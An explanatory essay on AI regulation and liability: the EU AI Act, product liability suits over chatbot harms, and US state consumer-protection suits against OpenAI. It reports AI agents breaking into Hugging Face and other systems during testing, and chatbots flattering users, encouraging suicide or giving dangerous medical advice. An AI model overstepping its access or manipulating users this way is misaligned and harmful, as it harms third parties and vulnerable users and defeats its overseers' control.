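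The changes affect scope as well as timing. AI in machinery moves from the Act's main regime to the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend to give consistent protection by August 2028. Under the regulation, a component used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### Where the method breaks down

The official reasons for the delay were that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The method's reliance on standards is a basic weakness when the technology is new. Standards for lifts record decades of engineering experience, but there is no comparable experience in measuring fairness in a hiring tool. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of translating law into practice. Legislators write a general requirement, standards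 bodies or the Commission work out what it means for a given technology, and engineers turn the result into software and tests. The sector-specific standards needed at the second level are still missing.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see this as only partly a failure. They argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary because developers, auditors and regulators learn what a requirement means by negotiating over it, and that fixing the details too early would cut this learning short. This is a reasonable argument against hasty standards but a weaker one for postponing the duties, since companies that don't yet have to comply have less reason to take part in the negotiation.

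Missing standards also affect providers unevenly. A provider of biometric identification with no standard or common specification to follow must have a notified body assess its system, which increases outside scrutiny. The maker of a hiring tool assesses itself whether or not standards exist, but without them it has less guidance, and a regulator who disagrees with the result has no agreed measure to cite.

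The practical case for self-assessment is that the developer knows the system best, and that sending every hiring and credit tool to a notified body would require many more qualified assessors. But self-assessment also lets a company decide whether its own product passes, and the company loses sales if it fails. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other fields in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It has no experience to judge by yet, because no company has had to carry out the procedure for a hiring tool.

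The deepest problem is that the Act relies on an intended purpose. It defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, advertising and documentation. This works for software sold to rank CVs. But if the bank's personnel department instead gives CVs to a general chatbot and asks for the ten best, the chatbot's developer may never have intended or tested that use. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so the bank would be responsible for how the developer designed the chatbot.

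The original provider normally has to help by handing over documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access for tests. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the bank with the duties but without that help. However, a separate rule still requires suppliers to agree in writing on the information they will give to the maker of a high-risk system.

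An image generator can fall under the newest ban even if its provider never intended it to make intimate pictures of real people. The ban applies if such pictures are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. This test looks at a system's foreseeable misuse instead of its purpose, which suits general-purpose AI much better. It is easier to apply here than elsewhere because a forbidden picture is easier to recognise than, for example, an unfair ranking of applicants.

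### Risks that no victim can sue over

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues contrast the EU's duties, which apply before harm occurs, with the American reliance on sectoral rules, voluntary standards and liability afterwards. Despite its faults, the European method can address risks that liability cannot. A market surveillance authority can act without an injured claimant, and in some cases without a breach of the rules. If a hiring tool ranks an applicant 400th instead of 40th, the applicant will probably never find out, but an authority can ask for the test results and logs. A developer also has to check, before anybody has tried, whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

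Shavell's comparison of penalties for acts with penalties for harm supports this approach where the possible damage is larger than any company could pay. It also shows how the Act could fail. A company with a turnover of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €30 million for neglecting its duties as a model provider. If it saves €50 million by skipping the safety work, the fine alone will not deter it, even if it is certain to be fined. The AI Office's power to take the model off the market is then the more serious threat.

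Liability still has the advantage, as Shavell noted, that the state needn't know the danger beforehand. This favors relying more on liability for familiar accidents with a known victim. It matters little for a pandemic, because the evidence would come only after people had died. The case for duties before release is therefore strongest for systemic-risk models, but the Act requires no formal assessment of those models before release.

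## Product liability and compensation after harm

To win compensation under product liability law in the United States or Europe, a claimant must show that the thing that caused the harm was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

A suit from October 2026 raises all four. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

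### Product or service

In American law, a carmaker can be strictly liable for a defective car, but a doctor or an architect, who sells a service, is generally liable only for carelessness or intentional wrongdoing. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024), explains that courts drew this line to protect professionals from strict liability. A chatbot is hard to classify as a product or a service. OpenAI supplies the same software to hundreds of millions of people, as a manufacturer would, but the chatbot can also give a user a schedule for reducing a medicine, which patients normally get from a doctor.

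Sharkey would allow claims over risks of grave and widespread harm, and thinks AI's scale is enough to make it a product. She points out that this area of law has changed with technology before. At one time, only the dealership could sue a manufacturer over a defective car, because only the dealership had a contract with it. The New York case *MacPherson v. Buick* let drivers and even pedestrians sue too. Her test is weak because a bestselling diet book might also pass it, yet American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products.

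The best-known ruling on whether an AI app is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Character Technologies runs an app on which people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims that arose from ideas or expressions within it.

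The internet law scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction seems workable for missing age checks, which a jury can assess without reading any conversations, but much less so for the tapering schedule, where the text itself allegedly caused the harm. The parents in that case allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, which sounds more like a complaint about a service than a product.

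Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had made a component of the app, because the underlying model originated at Google. Goldman worries that this could make any company that licenses its model to others strictly liable for whatever they build with it. Developers might then stop licensing their models, leaving the market to a few large firms. Sharkey sees component liability as an established principle that courts can extend to foundation models, since the supplier of a part may be best placed to make the whole product safe. But Garcia alleged that Google had done much more than supply a model, since it had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

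### Defects, and a $2 million safeguard

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack that makes a soft-drink bottle explode. This category will rarely apply to a chatbot, because every copy of a model is the same. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. The third kind is a failure to warn users about a risk that isn't obvious.

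Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the dangers of the design with its benefits, often by asking what a safer design would have cost. Sharkey reports that most courts now use some form of risk-utility test. California, where families have filed many of the chatbot suits, accepts either test. Under its risk-utility test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

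Suppose a chatbot company could spend $2 million on a safeguard that recognises users in crisis and connects them to a counsellor. Without it, six people will suffer injuries costing $1 million each. The safeguard would prevent $6 million of harm for $2 million, so a design without it is defective. If all six sue and win, the company pays $6 million and would have been $4 million better off installing the safeguard. The result depends on the estimates:

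| Facts | Full cost of the safeguard | Harm it prevents | Is the design defective without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2 million | $6 million | Yes |
| It prevents only one injury | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| It also cuts off harmless conversations worth $5 million to other users | $7 million | $6 million | No |

In court, the two sides would probably argue most about the last row. A conversation that comforts a lonely person has no market price, and the company holds most of the data on how often the safeguard would interrupt such a conversation.

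In the second row, the injured person gets nothing on a design claim, although the injury is just as bad. Under strict liability for all harm, the company would pay that person $1 million but still wouldn't install the safeguard, because paying the claim costs less. The choice between the rules therefore affects who bears the loss more than how safe the chatbot is. Both rules also depend on victims suing. If only two of the original six sue, the company pays $2 million, the same as the price of the safeguard, and has no financial reason to install it.

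The consumer-expectation test avoids this calculation, but it only works if ordinary people know what to expect. They know what to expect from brakes, but one chatbot user may expect a doctor's accuracy and another may expect a toy. Advertising that calls a chatbot reliable may raise expectations, and a notice that it makes mistakes may lower them, so a company has some control over the standard a jury will apply.

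Warnings are cheaper than redesign, but a claimant who sues over a missing warning has to show that it would have changed what happened. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted this as enough to let the claim continue. Goldman asks whether a parent who didn't use the app would ever have seen the warning. The duty to warn can also continue after release. Sharkey compares AI developers to drug companies, which must revise their labels as evidence of new hazards emerges. By that comparison, a developer that tested its model before launch would still have to take account of what users report afterwards.

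### Causation and the claim that the AI acted alone

The claimant must then show that the defect caused the injury. In chatbot cases, a human decision usually comes between the two. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He would have to show that without that advice he would have gone to a doctor sooner, and that a doctor would probably have prevented the embolism.

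Product liability claims face another difficulty when a user attacks a third person. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence would be weaker if the conversations had described the plan, so the chat logs may matter more than how the model works.

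The opacity of AI does not always prevent a court from finding fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that fact alone. Courts will find it harder to infer fault from a chatbot's answer to a despairing user, because there is no equally clear rule for how a chatbot should respond.

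California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Suppose a clinic tells a software agent to tidy its files, the agent deletes a patient's allergy record, and the patient then receives the wrong drug. The developer can't escape liability by saying that the agent made the decision, but it can still argue that something else caused the injury or that the clinic was partly at fault. It can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, and a negligence claim can fail on that ground.

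### Losses outside the claim

Product liability mainly compensates physical injury and damage to property. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice and the user pays a penalty, the user has lost only money, and American courts generally leave such losses to contract law or to claims for misrepresentation. They do this partly to limit the number of claims. One software fault can cost thousands of businesses a day's sales, and those losses can spread to suppliers and staff with no obvious limit.

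Several of the people suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT damaged their own mental health. American courts have traditionally been wary of claims for mental harm without physical injury, so these claimants may face an obstacle that families suing over a death do not.

### Free speech and Section 230

Even a claimant who can prove all four elements may lose to a free speech defence, because the First Amendment limits the damages that courts can award for protected speech. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Character Technologies argued in its motion to dismiss that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*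 (2025) recounts that the company compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the ruling leaves the main question open. According to the Free Speech Center, she did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the claimant's allegations as true, and Conway could have reached a different view once she had evidence.

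Most commentary on this part of the ruling is hostile. Goldman says that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real dispute is over who is speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also says the ruling is mistaken, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory. Goldman's point about words is hard to answer, but even if everything the character wrote is protected, a company might still be liable for letting a 14-year-old use the app at all hours without an age check. Goldman replies that design choices are expression too, and that the Constitution bars the state from requiring age checks online. If courts agree with him on both points, little of the product claim would remain.

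Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, although lawyers on both sides will keep citing it. One of Sharkey's arguments for product liability is that lawsuits bring out information about risks that regulators can use. The settlement weakens that argument, because a case that ends early and privately brings out much less.

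Section 230 offers a different defence, against liability for content that other people provide. The statute doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content. The defence might cover a paragraph that a chatbot reproduces from someone's website, but it probably doesn't cover a new medication schedule that a chatbot composes for a particular patient, because no outside author wrote the schedule. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the protection, but the court did not decide the point.

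A claimant can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast. The claim concerned the feature, so it did not treat Snap as the publisher of anyone's message.

The First Amendment and Section 230 defences are awkward to combine. A company that claims a speaker's First Amendment rights is saying that the output is its own expression, but to use Section 230 it must say that the content came from somebody else. Goldman notes that Character Technologies avoided this problem by relying on listeners' rights, so it did not have to say who had produced the words.

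### The California cases

The same legal questions now arise in a large group of suits against OpenAI. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve of them under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but it did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI supported the families' request for coordination. Two other claimants opposed it, including the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself. Coordination puts the cases before one judge, who can decide shared questions once and manage the exchange of evidence.

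The claims show how lawyers write a complaint to fit a legal framework. The families say that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. They point to its memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. Under *Garcia*, such features count as part of the product. Individual sentences in which ChatGPT endorsed a suicidal thought may be more shocking, but claims based on them are more exposed to a free-speech defence. The Raine family has spread its risk further by combining strict liability and negligence with claims for wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

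*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the families, filed four more suits in October and expects them to join the coordinated cases. That same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, mainly over its safety claims. One of the new private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count could support a claim that the software reinforced an obsession, but it doesn't establish whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to the subject.

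### The European directive

The EU has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. Its new liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product. Each member state must pass its own law to achieve the results the directive requires by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim damages from the state.

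A chatbot on the market before 9 December stays under the 1985 rules at first. A substantial change can make it count as newly marketed, including a change made through an update or by the system's continued learning. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The test for a defect resembles the consumer-expectation test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale and its cybersecurity. A manufacturer that controls updates stays responsible for defects the updates introduce and for failing to supply those needed to keep the product safe.

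The directive changes most in the area of proof. Suppose an app miscalculates a diabetic user's insulin dose and the user collapses. The user first has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the app's log and a hospital record. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if any of the following is true:

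- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances or during foreseeable use.

If the app is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. Proof may still be excessively difficult after the company discloses its evidence, for example if it hands over thousands of pages of model evaluations that no affordable expert can interpret. The user then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

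A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. States may restrict this defence under certain conditions. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often find out what a model can do only after release. But a company that skipped a known kind of test would struggle to use it.

The directive is less clear about harm from words. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot gave someone a harmful medication schedule could argue that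 the same reasoning applies. The better view is probably that software designed to produce advice is defective if the advice is dangerous, whereas a newspaper only prints what its columnist wrote. The court has not settled this for chatbots.

Discrimination, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive. Someone wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring tool must therefore claim under other national law, where the usual rules of fault and proof apply.

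### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people and companies bring claims under national fault rules. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output, but it would not have introduced strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

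*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support the Commission's president split on 22 October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which have yet to take effect. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also said repeatedly that the Act is enough. The centre-right is not entirely united, since one of its members, Axel Voss, has been among those pointing to gaps.

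Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger than her charger example, which the new product liability directive would cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A European company in the same position would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and generally requires a product that has reached the market. The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its fines don't go to victims. Kokalari's argument is better as a reason to avoid more compliance work than as an answer to who pays. But reviving the 2022 text would only partly help, since the victim would still have to show that the developer was at fault.

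### American proposals after the breach

In the United States, the break-in led to proposals for new liability rules on autonomous cyberattacks. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on 30 September 2026 and summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill that would impose civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

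Hawley's plan was narrower than the strict liability his slogan describes. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it generally requires knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A victim who can already sue for negligence under state law would gain little from that standard. The plan would add more to criminal law by making clear that hacking penalties apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Ryan Calo doubts a prosecution over an attack launched by an AI would succeed under current law, because the company would have to be at least reckless.

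Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, thinks that existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection law could already cover such attacks. He still wants legislation, because he expects years of confusing case law without it. He proposed strict liability where an AI agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would then not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard while the industry has few settled safety practices. Calo is more optimistic about negligence and told Axios that it can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

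In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a model bill that goes further for catastrophes. A developer would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from its frontier model, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted unexpectedly, which California's law still allows in some forms. Every frontier developer in the chain would be liable for the whole loss and could recover shares from the others afterwards. If one went bankrupt, the other developers, rather than the victims, would bear its share. The drawback is that a developer with a small part in the harm could have to pay for all of it.

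Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports, citing Politico. In the spring, OpenAI had backed a state bill to limit liability for catastrophic AI harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The two positions are compatible if the framework combines a duty to pay with a cap on the amount or a safe harbour for companies that follow certain rules. Altman's proposal could make it easier or harder for victims to recover compensation, depending on the standard of fault and any cap, which he has not specified.

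Most Republicans at the hearing were wary of new regulation because of competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst said that if the United States paused, China wouldn't. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ernst's argument is against a pause, which liability doesn't require. Liability could slow some releases because it raises the expected cost of releasing a dangerous system, but a developer whose agents don't break into other people's computers would have little to pay.

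## Consumer protection and unfair business practices

A company can break consumer protection law by telling customers something untrue about its product, even if nobody is injured. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Every state has a similar statute that its attorney general can use, and ten states have sued OpenAI since June 2026.

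### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement of 1983. It has three elements:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC takes that group's point of view.
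3. The point is material, which means it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The company need not have meant to deceive anyone.

A business practice can be unfair even if the business makes no statement. Under a 1994 amendment to the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has long accepted that a small loss to many people can be a substantial injury, as can a significant risk of concrete harm.

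Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers but has never tested it on the conversations that distressed teenagers have. The advertisement is probably deceptive, even if no teenager has come to harm. Now suppose the company makes no claim about safety but designs the chatbot to keep 14-year-olds talking at three in the morning. An enforcer would have to rely on unfairness, with evidence about the injuries, what parents could have done to prevent them, and the design's benefits. Unfairness therefore takes more work to prove than deception, which helps explain why the suits against OpenAI focus so much on its promises.

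Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act repeats the federal wording and requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret that wording. It also bans "unconscionable" practices and treats a breach of certain other consumer rules as a breach of the Act. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI also relies on an older, looser definition of unfairness, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous.

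### Enforcement without an injured claimant

Families suing OpenAI over a death have to prove that ChatGPT caused it, while an attorney general who alleges deception generally has to show only that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them. The state can therefore stop a false claim before anybody acts on it. It can also bring cases that customers are unlikely to bring themselves, since misled customers often never find out, and those who do have usually lost too little to hire a lawyer.

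Public enforcers can seek injunctions, refunds and civil penalties, but their powers differ. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had long used to win refunds in court allows only injunctions. The agency can still obtain refunds in other ways, but they are slower. It also generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, only for violating an order or a more specific rule. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation in its first suit against a company, and "wilful" includes conduct the company should have known was unfair or deceptive.

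The FTC has also made companies delete models and algorithms developed from personal data. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their pictures, and had to destroy the models it had trained on their photos. A year later, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms it had developed with data collected from children without proper parental consent. These were small products compared with ChatGPT. Florida alleges that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 and uses conversations to improve ChatGPT, so the same reasoning could in principle lead to the deletion of a model worth billions of dollars. However, the state asks only for limits on collecting and processing that data.

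### Counting violations

The total penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. Suppose a company publishes 20 misleading advertisements, 100,000 users each see all of them, and the maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. The maximum total is $200,000 if the court counts each advertisement, $1 billion if it counts each user, and $20 billion if it counts each user's viewing of each advertisement.

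| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 20 | $200,000 |
| Each user who saw any of them | 100,000 | $1 billion |
| Each advertisement that each user saw | 2,000,000 | $20 billion |

Florida's request for penalties does not specify how to count violations. In a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court held that violations should be counted by the number of people who received the misrepresentations, not the number of different misrepresentations. In a later Californian case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge counted about 275,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the legal maximum. An appeal court cut the total from about $344 million to about $302 million.

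How a court counts violations also affects deterrence. If a misleading campaign earns $50 million, taking the profit away would require 5,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $10,000 each. A court could reach that number more easily by counting users instead of advertisements, since the Florida Attorney General estimates that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. A judge is unlikely to impose the maximum for every user, because the law allows smaller penalties and the Constitution forbids excessive fines, but the possibility gives the state leverage in settlement talks. Penalties normally go to the state, so misled users would have to rely on refunds.

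### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June. The complaint quotes a company post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and a statement that safety is core to OpenAI's mission. It also cites Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket. It describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, which the state says do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. The alleged harms include help for mass shooters, encouragement of suicide, addiction among minors and a loss of critical thinking.

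These claims vary in strength. A statement about a company's mission resembles the general boasting that courts tend to excuse because reasonable buyers don't rely on it. The promise about teenagers is specific enough to test. Florida also argues that ChatGPT's first-person language and displays of emotion falsely represent it as having human characteristics. This argument is more convincing for young children, since most adults know they are using software. As evidence of unreliability, the state cites a study that found problems in about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about the news. The study covered several companies' products and is weak evidence about ChatGPT's advice on farming or medicine.

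Four of the ten counts use Florida's trade practices act. The rest are for negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, a long-established wrong that covers harm to the health or comfort of a community. One of the four trade practices counts uses a federal law on children's online privacy to judge unfairness but expressly makes no federal claim. That drafting seems to have helped Florida keep the case in its own courts. A federal judge returned it there in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

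Suing over advertising also avoids two defences that complicate the private injury suits. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising, and Section 230 doesn't protect OpenAI's slogans because OpenAI wrote them itself. Florida's claims about what ChatGPT tells users don't avoid these defences.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They say it kept up a façade of safety through its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age rating it claimed for its app.

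These states allege harms that include encouragement of violence and delusions, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. They also allege poor tax advice, a financial harm that product liability law usually does not cover. Montana adds claims under its privacy law. Iowa's claims go well beyond advertising, with a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Texas followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 23 October. *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an analysis by OpenAI's own ChatGPT-6 of the petition. According to this analysis, Texas relies on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and on the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation. The state points to invented legal citations, unreliable medical advice and the deaths of several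 users to challenge claims that OpenAI built ChatGPT with safety in mind and with protections for teenagers.

The analysis identifies a weakness in the SCOPE claim. Most of that law covers services where users have profiles and post content for one another, which does not obviously describe a private conversation with a chatbot. The deception claim avoids this problem because it concerns what OpenAI told the public. The analysis also finds that Texas often uses evidence that ChatGPT can behave dangerously to claim that OpenAI deliberately designed it that way for profit. Texas doesn't need to prove that motive to show that an advertisement was misleading.

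### Connecticut's list of duties

The privacy group EPIC welcomed Florida's suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), arguing that no law has an AI exemption. That is a fair point, but under a general ban on unfair practices, a company may not know what counts as an adequate safety test or age check until a court decides.

Connecticut has written more specific rules in Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026. The act covers AI companions, AI tools in employment, the labelling of AI-generated content, and disclosures connected to AI subscriptions and mass layoffs. It also sets up a regulatory sandbox (a supervised scheme for trying out new products) and protects whistleblowers who raise concerns about frontier models. Enforcement is exclusively through the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity,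 and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The first provisions took effect on 1 October, and more will follow on 1 January 2027.

Putting specific duties under a trade practices statute can make the state's case much simpler. In an ordinary unfairness case, the state has to prove every part of the unfairness test. If the legislature makes the breach of a listed duty an unfair practice in itself, the state only has to prove the breach, such as a missing disclosure. The statute also provides an experienced enforcer and existing remedies for the new rules.

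The disadvantage is that consumer law suits some of the subjects better than others. A whistleblower at an AI company is not acting as a consumer, and neither is an employee about to lose a job. Connecticut's trade practices act normally lets people who have lost money or property sue, but exclusive enforcement appears to leave breaches of the AI rules to the state attorney general. Enforcement would then depend on that office's priorities and budget.

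### Florida's request to halt new models

On 28 September, Florida asked the judge in its case for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the suit continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the state cites an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), the attorney general argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

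Florida's lawyers also cite OpenAI's public support for regulation, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But an executive can, without contradicting himself, support a slowdown that binds every company and oppose one that binds only his own. OpenAI's spokesman responded by calling for policies that apply to the whole industry.

Florida's statute covers unfair and deceptive acts in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods and services. Training a model that nobody can yet buy is not obviously any of these. The June complaint alleges that OpenAI offers a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, and a judge could move fairly easily from that to an order against releasing untested models in Florida. An order against developing them would require a further argument that development itself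 endangers Floridians. The Hugging Face break-in supports that argument because it happened during a test, but the victim was another company.

Texas has asked for an order that fits consumer law better. According to Hetzscholdt, it would forbid OpenAI from releasing new models to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator has endorsed their safeguards. OpenAI could still train models without that endorsement. The EU's AI Act does not require a similar check before general-purpose models are released.

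Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the Florida motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause makes an urgent order look less necessary, but OpenAI can resume training at any time, and courts don't usually drop a case just because the defendant has stopped voluntarily.

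The eight states that sued in October want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. There is no accepted way to prove that a model is aligned, so this condition could amount to a ban in practice.

### The nonprofits' case against five companies

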